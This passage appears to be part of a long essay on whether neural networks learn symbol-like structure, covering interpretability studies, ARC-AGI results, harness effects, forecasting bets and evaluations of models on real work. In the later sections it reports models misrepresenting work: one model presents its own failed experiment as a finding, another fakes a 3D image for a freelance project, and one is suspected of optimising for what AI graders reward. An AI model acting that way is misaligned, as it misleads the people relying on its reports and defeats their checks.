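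The heads' output also kept traces of the particular words, so the variables were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest this could be why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on the subject matter, as people's does in Wason's card puzzle. The evidence comes from one model and two very simple patterns, so it doesn't show that models use this mechanism in all their reasoning.

### How a network learns to follow variables

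Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, watched such a mechanism develop. They trained a small transformer on 450,000 programs, each 17 lines long. Each of the first 16 lines sets a letter to a digit or to another letter, and the network had to give the value of the letter named in the last line. If a program contains k = 2, j = k and w = j, the value of w is 2. The network had to follow chains of up to four steps and ignore irrelevant lines.

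| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network had learned |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 800 | About 12% | The answer is a digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | About 56% | The answer is often in the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Rising to over 99.9% | How to follow the chain |

The researchers then changed the digit at the start of a chain and copied the resulting internal states into a run on the original program. They saw the value pass from one line of the chain to the next in successive layers. The network represented letters and digits in separate parts of its internal states, and swapping only one part had the expected effect 92% of the time for digits and 87% for letters. Marcus had argued that a mind must keep variables separate from their values, and ordinary training produced that separation in this network.

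The network also kept its old shortcut. When the answer was in the first line, it still sent that digit straight to the end of the program, often without following the chain. An ordinary program for running code would treat all lines alike. The test programs had the same letters, digits and chain lengths as the training programs, so the near-perfect score doesn't show that the network could follow longer chains. If each step takes about one layer, its 12 layers would limit how long a chain it could follow.

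### A board the network never saw

Variables and bindings help a network keep track of what its input contains. A network that has them may or may not also represent the situation that produced the input. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a world model in this sense as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data.

The best-known example is a transformer trained on 20 million games of Othello, each written as a list of moves. Its training data included no description of the rules or the board. In Othello, a player who places a disc turns over any opposing discs trapped between that disc and another of the player's own, so a square can change colour several times after someone plays there.

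*Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that a nonlinear probe could read the Othello board from the network's internal states, but linear probes did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they did poorly because they labelled discs as black or white, whereas the network represents discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Linear probes worked well when the labels matched the network's representation.

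*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked how much of the board one could guess from the moves without working out which discs they turn over. A linear probe of the network predicted the board with 99% accuracy, closing 92% of the gap between the best such guess and perfect accuracy, so the network must keep track of discs as they turn over.

It also uses this information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that when researchers changed the colour of a disc in the network's internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the changed board. This worked even for boards that can't arise in a real game, so the network can't have been recalling similar games. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network uses a representation of the board to predict moves, but argues that this doesn't show that language models understand the world in general.

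### Good orbits, no gravity

Kepler could predict planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their orbits, but Newton explained the orbits by a force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network would take the same step. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the next position scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

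The researchers then gave the network 1% of the true forces on the planets of our own solar system and retrained it to predict the rest, which it did badly. They also retrained it on forces in many more solar systems and looked for the formula that best matched its predictions. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The researchers instead got a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

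Vafa and colleagues also retrained Othello networks on small tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer for any two lists of moves that lead to the same position. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this measure, no better than a transformer that started the tasks with random weights, which scored 0.71. Training on Othello helped four other types of network, but none scored above 0.68. The networks tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves.

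This is compatible with the earlier Othello experiments, which showed, by changing a network's internal board, that the network uses it to predict moves. Retraining tests whether the network also builds on that board when learning something else.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with gravity to how the input was coded. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own random list of numbers to start with, so the untrained network represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added small random errors during training, which taught the network to recover from its own mistakes. They also varied how many past positions it could use.

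Over a short time step, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The acceleration depends only on where the planet is now, so two positions are enough. The table shows how accurately linear probes could read the force and the shape of the orbit from the network. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
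|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given a hundred positions found Kepler's solution and predicted orbits more accurately than the network limited to two. Training had rewarded only prediction, and the ellipse worked better for that. The result is weaker than the one for Othello because Liu and colleagues only read the internal states and didn't change them. They also chose the limit of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws.

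### Do these findings refute the critics or support them?

Yang and colleagues think their results partly support the cognitive scientists' case and partly contradict it. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that thought needs symbols, and Llama turned out to have something like them. But Llama acquired this machinery in training, whereas Marcus said it must be innate. McCoy and colleagues point out that a child might still need an innate head start, because language models learn from far more words than a child hears.

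A mechanism found in one successful network may not be necessary in every other. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers on ABA and ABB patterns. They swapped the internal representation of A for that of B and counted how often the answer switched to fit the other pattern. When the training patterns used 100 different tokens, the answer switched 5% of the time, although the network could solve new problems. It switched almost every time with 500 or more tokens, and 95% of the time with 100 tokens and ten patterns instead of two.

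A network can thus solve the task without symbol-like variables, at least when problems resemble those it has practised. More varied training makes shortcuts less useful and variables more useful. Networks trained on few tokens also developed variables, but only long after they had learned to give correct answers.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's defenders can reply that a network with variables implements a symbolic system, which the two men had always accepted was possible. The strength of this reply depends on how exact the implementation has to be. A computer's circuits are imprecise too, but they restore each signal to a clean 0 or 1 before errors can build up. In Llama, traces of particular words remain in the variables and may affect the answer.

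McCoy and colleagues therefore prefer Smolensky's view that networks approximate symbolic systems without exactly implementing them. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's representation of the full stop after it. This network got 71% right from the real representation and 96% from their idealized symbolic version. They take the difference as a sign that the real representation is a blurred copy of a symbolic structure. But they built the idealized version from the sentence itself, so it may have restored words that GPT-OSS had lost.

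The implementation reply also makes the symbolic theory less useful for forecasting. If its supporters say that any network that succeeds must be implementing symbols and any that fails lacks them, the theory can't predict which networks will succeed. Researchers can still test the theory by looking inside networks, because finding one that reasons well in unfamiliar cases without any symbol-like states would count against it.

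Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that symbolic systems such as logic and grammar may describe the problems a mind solves without being the mechanism that solves them. They borrow an example from the vision scientist David Marr, in which aerodynamics explains what a wing has to do, while feathers and muscles explain how a bird does it.

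Psychologists used to treat people's ability to combine ideas, say new things and learn quickly as evidence that the mind uses symbols. Griffiths and colleagues argue that this inference no longer works, because neural networks can do these things too. But they leave open the possibility that the networks do them by implementing symbols, in which case the old inference may have been right. They also stress that networks acquire these abilities from language, mathematics and computer code, which are symbolic systems that people made.

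### Attention as built-in structure

Networks learn induction heads in training, but these heads rely on attention, which people designed. Attention compares items by matching queries with keys and copies information by passing on values. "Compare" and "copy" are two of the basic instructions that Marcus suspected the brain has. Attention also uses the same weights for every word in the input, so what a head learns about copying in one place works in others. The networks in Marcus's experiments, by contrast, had to learn to copy each digit separately.

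Griffiths and colleagues compare attention to how a computer looks things up in memory. A supporter of Marcus could therefore argue that transformers start with some of the machinery he asked for and only have to learn to use it during training.

To test how much these variables depend on this design, Li and Webb removed several features of attention one at a time. The networks still developed variables for A and B. A plain network with no attention also developed them in all five training runs, though it needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with about 20,000 for a transformer.

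Attention was therefore helpful but not essential for this task. However, the task used only five tokens in fixed places, and the network without attention had separate weights for each place. Separate weights would be a serious handicap with text, where the same name can appear anywhere in a long document. The small transformers also reproduced only the first of Llama's three stages, and applied the pattern to new words by a different method.

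## Did computing power find the missing structure, or did people supply it?

Training turns random weights into mechanisms for copying and binding, but people designed the architecture and wrote the text used for training. The success of language models could therefore support either side of the dispute over forecasts from computing power. Enough computation may be able to produce whatever structure a mind needs, or people may have supplied the parts that mattered.

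Results from 2026 suggest that computing power and people both contributed. Training produced most of the organisation behind the models' new abilities, and some hand-built aids became less important as models improved. But on one test, a better memory raised a model's score from 63% to almost 100% while lowering the cost, so extra computing power can't explain that gain.

### Faster search and better search

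In the 2022 debate, Pinker argued that a thousandfold speed-up adds only about ten yes-or-no choices to a search through possible theories. Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", arguing that a sped-up Einstein would still find shortcuts instead of searching blindly.

In the comments, Ernest Davis imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected both relativity and atoms. He expected thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthroughs. He also doubted that anyone could say how much more a faster Einstein would have discovered.

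Pinker also argued that scientific progress depends on experiments, which can only go as fast as the physical world allows. Another commenter answered that the theories behind special relativity were in place by 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have worked out the theory 43 years before Einstein without any new data.

These thought experiments all change the speed of a mind whose ability is fixed. But computing power can also be used to improve that ability. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argued that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research was that general methods that use more computation win "by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Nielsen, summarising the essay, names search and learning as the two main methods.

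Researchers who build their own knowledge into a program often get better results at first. Sutton thought this knowledge also makes the program more complicated and harder to improve with more computation. His examples include Deep Blue's deep search, but the chess program also needed a hand-made formula for scoring positions.

Sutton wanted researchers to stop building in ideas about space, objects, other agents and symmetry, and to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover such things. Pinker and other believers in innate structure would say a mind needs several of those ideas from the start.

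Sutton's argument suggests that the best reply to the critics is that training uses computing power to find the right organisation. A network with a million weights, each limited to two values, has 2^1,000,000 possible settings, far too many to try. But the training examples show which way to shift every weight, so training has the kind of guidance that Pinker said a search needs.

Training GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would take about six months at Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed and about a century at Moravec's. Their estimates were of the speed needed to run a mind and did not include the computation needed to find one through training.

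The reply is still incomplete, because people choose the network's design, the measure of error and the training examples, and sometimes supply the search procedure too. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, but one commenter on Aaronson's blog pointed out that its designers had supplied the idea of searching through possible moves.

### Puzzles with a new rule each time

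The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system can work out a rule it has never seen. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to find the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape, for example.

No two puzzles have the same rule. The rules use only "core knowledge", basic ideas such as movement, counting and sameness that psychologists think people have from infancy. A system therefore gets little help from knowing facts, although its developers can still train it on similar puzzles.

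Most puzzles in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, combine several rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual contest, says that people can solve all of them without training. The best program in the 2025 contest solved 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. In the 2026 contest, Yi-Chia Chen's program solved 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%, according to results the organisers released on 4 December (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The programs had to solve hidden puzzles offline, so they couldn't use a large commercial model.

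A program called AlexNot shows what symbolic methods can do with very little computing power. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe how AlexNot looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. Its evolutionary search alters promising candidates and keeps the better ones, guided by pattern-matchers based on core knowledge. AlexNot has no neural network, and people can read every step of its reasoning.

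AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural program that won in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger take this as evidence that networks and symbols work better together, and don't want the field to go back to symbols alone.

The 2025 winner spent about 5,700 times as much per puzzle as AlexNot. If AlexNot's search were blind, that much extra computing would let it try every combination of only about 12 more yes-or-no choices. Better pattern-matchers would help more, but somebody would have to write them or find a way for a program to learn them.

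Learning them doesn't necessarily take an enormous network. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, less than 1/2,000 as many as GPT-3, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard after training from scratch.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. At each step the player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of allowed actions, without being told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time.

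Leading models did very poorly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In one game, Opus noticed that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the container before pouring to copy the target picture. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and sometimes completed a level by luck while misunderstanding the rules.

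Some of the trouble came from the harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

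The researchers kept the model's reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as much text. Chollet accepted that companies might use different settings if they clearly reported them and the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

In September 2026 the contest's organisers tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways on games that were not public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the cost of each full test:

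| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More reasoning made the tests cheaper because Astra needed fewer actions to finish a game, but the memory mattered more than the reasoning effort. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none" when the harness preserved its earlier work. When both harnesses led to a solution, the one that preserved earlier work used 49% fewer tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes.

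This is good evidence that operations need the right organisation, since the same weights did much better for less money. Memory is part of a cognitive architecture, and people designed this memory. But the harness contained no rules for any game and no core knowledge. It only stopped discarding what the model had worked out. OpenAI's models had learned in training to rely on that earlier work, and a person who forgot every plan after each move would also play badly.

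Constantin's title overstates the harness's contribution. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the non-public games, and Astra scored 62.7%. Most of that improvement must have come from the model. Faisal reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% with its reasoning preserved, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard tests with 81.2%.

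### Symbols that nobody asked for

ARC Prize also reported that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of the game. One note began with "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which recorded the level and the direction of a central part, and then listed the lengths of the game's mechanisms. Astra used fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of levels.

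Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, responded the same day. He had campaigned for nearly a decade for world models that combine networks with symbols, and he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product now built and used them. He called his reaction very tentative. He thought the key question was how robust the ability was, and he complained that outsiders knew little about how the system worked.

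He has a good case that symbols are useful for this kind of problem. Astra's notes keep a label such as "hub" separate from its current value, much as he said a mind must. They give less support to his older claim that such machinery must be innate, because ARC Prize reports that Astra developed the shorthand itself. That claim would be stronger if OpenAI had built a symbolic component into Astra, but ARC Prize's description doesn't mention one.

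The notes might also matter less than they appear to. Researchers could test this by changing a length in one note and checking whether Astra's next moves fit the new length. They have run similar tests on the internal states of other networks.

Other researchers have tried telling models to use symbols. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which the model writes a game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way. Its weights were the same as when it scored 13.3%, but the harness changed several things at once. It also gave the model a second attempt, with more reasoning, at any game where it scored below 80, and kept the better result.

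Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tried to separate the ingredients. He gave four versions of a system the same model, the same memory and the ability to write and run code:

1. The first had to keep a written description of the game.
2. The second also had to keep a working program that simulated the game.
3. The third received regular instructions to simplify that program.
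4. The fourth also had to check that its program exactly reproduced everything seen so far, and received tools for doing so.

Each version played 25 public games once with each of two models at two levels of reasoning effort. Switching to the better model or raising the effort often changed the results more than switching versions. With GPT-5.5, the system did better when it kept only a written description than when it also had to maintain a program. The version with checking always came first, but it used far more computing power, so its lead may not come from the checking alone.

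A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, needed even less help. At maximum effort, it completed every public level with only a written description, and took 41% fewer actions than people. So people didn't have to make it maintain a symbolic model of the game, though it may still have needed symbols, since it could write small programs at any time.

The competition for small, freely available models showed a similar pattern. Tufa Labs, which led at the end of June, found that hand-crafted tools made its model play worse, ARC Prize reports. The gains came from better models and from letting the model see images of the game. The third-placed entry had its best run with its extra machinery switched off. Sutton would have expected this, though Tufa's model played by writing Python, a symbolic language that people invented.

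### What the mathematical proofs add

Two mathematical results of 2026 came from learned models combined with a great deal of human work. Both concern problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, so the models can't have copied the answers from their training text.

On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is about a century of work for a single agent.

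By Pinker's arithmetic, 10,000 agents searching blindly could have explored only about 13 yes-or-no choices deeper than one agent in the same time. A proof of this kind involves vastly more choices, so the agents must have been good at picking promising steps. Pinker was right that the search needed guidance, but much of that guidance came from training.

Some of the structure may also have come directly from people. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute matters here because choosing the right method beforehand can eliminate most of a search.

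The human contribution to the second proof is clearer. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) he describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

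The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step by fixed rules. The checker is a symbolic program of the most traditional kind. A model that got 99.999% of the lines right would still make about 170 mistakes, and any one of them could invalidate the proof. The checker reliably finds such mistakes, so a model can correct them before they build up.

The checker accepts any valid proof, pointless or important, so the model and Alpöge had to choose a good approach. Marcus could fairly call the result a success for combining networks and symbols, while Sutton could point out that Lean is a general tool with no special strategy for the Riemann hypothesis.

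Mathematics also avoids the delay that Pinker thought would hold back a faster scientist, because proofs don't require laboratory experiments. Lean can't test a biologist's theory, so these proofs are weaker evidence about how much computing power would speed up the rest of science.

### Removing one part at a time

To find out what each part contributed, researchers would have to remove it and use the same number of operations without it. They could take Lean away from a team of agents and let the agents use the saved computing power to check one another's work. They could also replace 10,000 agents with one that runs 10,000 times as long, or choose an unsolved problem and give no human hints.

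One such result wouldn't be enough, because almost any useful part helps at some level of computing power. If computing power can find the missing structure, a model should learn its own substitute for the part as computing power grows, and removing the part should hurt performance less. If people have to supply the part, removing it should still hurt performance however much computing power the model gets.

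In Rodionov's results, computing power seems to have found the missing structure, since the stronger model could finish the games without the programs he had required. With memory, people seem to supply the structure, because training can teach a model to write better notes but can't let it recall reasoning that the harness has deleted.

The same test could apply to the network's design. Repeating a leading model's training without attention would be extremely expensive, so the evidence comes from small networks. In Li and Webb's very simple task, about twice as much training made up for the lack of attention, so computing power could replace a part that people had designed.

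## Which weaknesses named by the critics remain in the newest models?

Gary Marcus has been listing the faults of neural networks since the 1990s. He usually attributes each one to a missing part, such as a record for each individual, a model of how the world works or a reliable long-term memory. A fault he identifies can be real even if the missing part he names isn't its cause.

At the end of 2026, leading models still invent facts, fall short of professionals in open-ended work and retain little of what they encounter after training. They seldom make the common-sense mistakes that GPT-3 made. Marcus's explanation best fits the memory problem. Invented facts and poor judgement may depend more on what developers reward in training.

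### Invented facts

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus argued that a network which stores people as overlapping sets of features will spread one person's properties to others. Suppose a network has one input unit for each feature and an output unit for "won the lottery". Rose is a retired nurse from Leeds who keeps bees. Training the network on Rose's win raises the weights from her four active units equally, to 0.25 each, so that the output reaches 1. June is a retired nurse from Leeds who keeps cats. She shares three of Rose's features, so the output for her is 0.75, which marks her as a likely winner too.

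Marcus thought a mind needs a separate record for each individual, as a shop's database has a row for each customer. A new fact about one person would then change only that person's record.

A language model can make a similar error when asked about an obscure scientist, naming a university or prize that would suit someone of that kind but is wrong for that person. Models can keep individuals apart within a text they are reading, using the binding tags that Feng and Steinhardt found, but they store what they learned in training across shared weights.

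The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess at factual questions instead of admitting they don't know the answer. Its "hallucination rate" is calculated only from the questions a model failed to answer correctly. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

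If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, the one with Astra's rate will give about 24 wrong answers and the one with Argon's rate will give one or two. Gaps in knowledge don't explain Astra's high rate, because only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly.

Such a wide spread is hard to explain by architecture. All these models are large networks that store knowledge in shared weights, and no maker has announced a model that keeps a separate record for each person. Google released Argon and Carbon only four weeks apart, yet Carbon's rate is almost three times Argon's. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's improvement to fewer hallucinations.

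Training could easily produce such differences. If a developer gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing, so the model learns to guess. If the developer also subtracts a point for a wrong answer, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average, so guessing raises the average score only when *p* is above a half. The network's design is the same in both cases. The companies don't publish their scoring in enough detail to confirm that this explains the differences.

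Marcus could still be right about where the false answers come from. When Argon declines to answer, it has some signal that its answer would be unreliable, but it may still mix up similar people as badly as Astra does. Researchers could force both models to answer and check how often their false claims about one person are true of a similar person.

### Frogs, juice and a bathing suit

Marcus tested GPT-2's common sense by having it continue short stories. In one, six frogs sat on a log, then two left and three joined, and GPT-2 put the number of frogs at 17. He and Ernest Davis later ran the same kind of test on GPT-3. When a thirsty person in one story added a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died. In another story, it had a lawyer wear a bathing suit to court.

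Marcus concluded that the models lacked "cognitive models of the world" and that it was time to invest in other approaches. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in 2022 that most of the flaws on Marcus's lists had disappeared in later versions. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Alexander thought the child was doing what adults do, only worse, and doubted that she lacked some part that adults have. He thought a larger network might improve as a child does.

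Alexander's argument resembles the old forecasts from computing power. GPT-2 had about a billion weights and GPT-3 about 100 billion, and Alexander estimated 100 trillion for the brain, a figure he called "irresponsible". By that estimate, GPT-3 was a thousand times smaller than a brain, so its failures were weak evidence of what a brain-sized network could do. A brain-sized network might still fail, and Alexander put the chances of success at close to 50–50.

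Marcus accepted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but he offered to bet that he and Davis could still find many failures within a day of getting GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. If a model fails on one prompt in a hundred, someone who tries 300 prompts has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, so finding failures this way doesn't show whether a model fails often or rarely.

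By late 2026 the simple blunders were rare. Mollick (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 and wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its uneven performance was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". But common sense also includes working out what another person wants. Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems and still misjudge what its user had asked for.

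Marcus took the blunders of AI systems as evidence that they lacked world models. Later systems stopped making those blunders, so his explanation has lost much of its support. The later systems may still lack accurate models of some things, just as the network that predicted orbits had not learned Newton's law, but the old tests no longer show it.

### The bets with Alexander

Alexander also made five predictions in 2022, and Marcus accepted two as bets. Both bets are about the first system that most people agree is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

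| To build an AGI, researchers will need | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| A new paradigm of some kind | 60% | 90% |
| A new paradigm centred on adding symbolic systems | 34% | 80% |

Nobody can settle either bet until people agree that AGI has arrived, and Mollick calls Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI. Marcus is in a good position to win the first bet. In 2022 he said he would count it as a new paradigm if language models became one component of a larger system that could store symbolic statements in memory and read them back. Developers have trained models to reason at length and given them memory and the ability to run programs.

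The wording of the second bet helps Alexander, because it counts a symbolic system only if people added it deliberately. GPT-6 Astra developed its shorthand for the ARC-AGI-3 games itself. The ability to write and run programs is harder to classify, because people did add it deliberately.

### Ten tasks for 2027

Marcus made a more concrete bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus then gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000, so the bet is worth taking for him only if he has at least a 91% chance of winning. On the prediction site Metaculus, early forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

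Marcus had also predicted, as *2025 in AI predictions* records, that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In September 2026 he said that none had been met. But the bet asks whether a task is technically feasible, for about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of a person's work, even if nobody has tried it. By that standard, the tasks stood as follows in December 2026:

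1. **Follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarise it without spoilers.** This is undecided. A fair test needs a film that no review in the training text describes, and some way of checking the laughter.
2. **Answer questions about a new novel, including what it only implies.** This is probably feasible, since a whole novel fits into a leading model's input. The word "reliably" in the terms leaves room for dispute.
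3. **Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions.** This is close. Fable 5.2 built a website about a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and Mollick found no major errors in it. He called the first version "accurate and joyless".
4. **Master almost any new video game within hours.** GPT-6 Astra did this for the ARC-AGI-3 games when its harness kept its reasoning. Those games are much simpler than most commercial ones, which the bet also covers.
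5. **Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.** This is probably feasible, because a program can look up every citation. Someone must still check that each case supports the argument.
6. **Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert.** This is not met. Even a very low rate of mistakes would usually leave a bug somewhere in a program that long. The newest version of the coding test FrontierCode asks whether a project's maintainer would accept the change, as Artificial Analysis (2026) explains. On an earlier version, the best score in October was 56%.
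7. **Write Pulitzer-calibre books almost unaided.** This is not met. A forecaster's review, *hurtling through 2026*, found that models could not yet write even a text adventure game as good as one of the best by people.
8. **Write Oscar-calibre screenplays almost unaided.** This is not met either. Fable 5.2 made a short video with a twist ending from a single request, and Mollick thought it was expert work, but a feature film is a much longer test.
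9. **Make Nobel-calibre discoveries almost unaided.** This is arguable. AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The terms also require the discovery to be "paradigm-shifting", and solving a known problem may not qualify.
10. **Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check.** This looks feasible after Claude's 17 million lines of Lean for the Riemann hypothesis. But the suggested test is 20 papers out of 20, so a single failure would be enough to lose.

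Marcus's statement that AI had completed none of the tasks now looks too strong, at least for formal proofs. He could still win the bet, because even if the judges accept seven tasks, Brundage would still need AI to write bug-free code, a prize-worthy book or a prize-worthy screenplay.

A commenter under the bet objected that few people could do the hardest tasks, so a machine could fail them and still be generally intelligent. It would also be hard to identify what the machine lacks from its failure. A machine might write a dull novel because it understands people poorly, or because its training never rewarded interesting novels.

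### Work that nobody can mark automatically

The research group Epoch AI tested models on jobs its own staff do, such as designing charts and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements. If an employee had handed in any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for changes.

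In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 studied examples of Epoch's charts and produced a cluttered one. But Epoch had already dropped a simpler chart task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

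A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

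Progress on paid work has still been very fast. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best score was 2.5% in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026). In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Better harnesses may explain some of the gain, since the index's organisers now run each model in its strongest available harness.

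Marcus would expect a system without a good model of the world to misread its own failed experiment, as Astra did. The lack of such a model can't be the whole explanation, because Hong and colleagues found that the same systems did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis. Such work is easy to reward in training because a program can often check it, whereas taste and judgement are harder to check.

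AI judges don't fully solve this problem. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a freelance project in which GPT-5.5 faked a 3D image. A judge could catch the fake only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the shapes, and an AI judge that couldn't use the software well would miss it. A model trained with that judge would get as much reward for the fake as for honest work. Mowshowitz suspects something similar of GPT-6.2 Astra, which he found very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly.

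The critics were right that success on tests exaggerates what a model can do at work. The evidence doesn't show that this gap comes from a missing symbolic component, and a sixteenfold rise in about a year suggests that better training and harnesses can close much of it.

### Learning on the job

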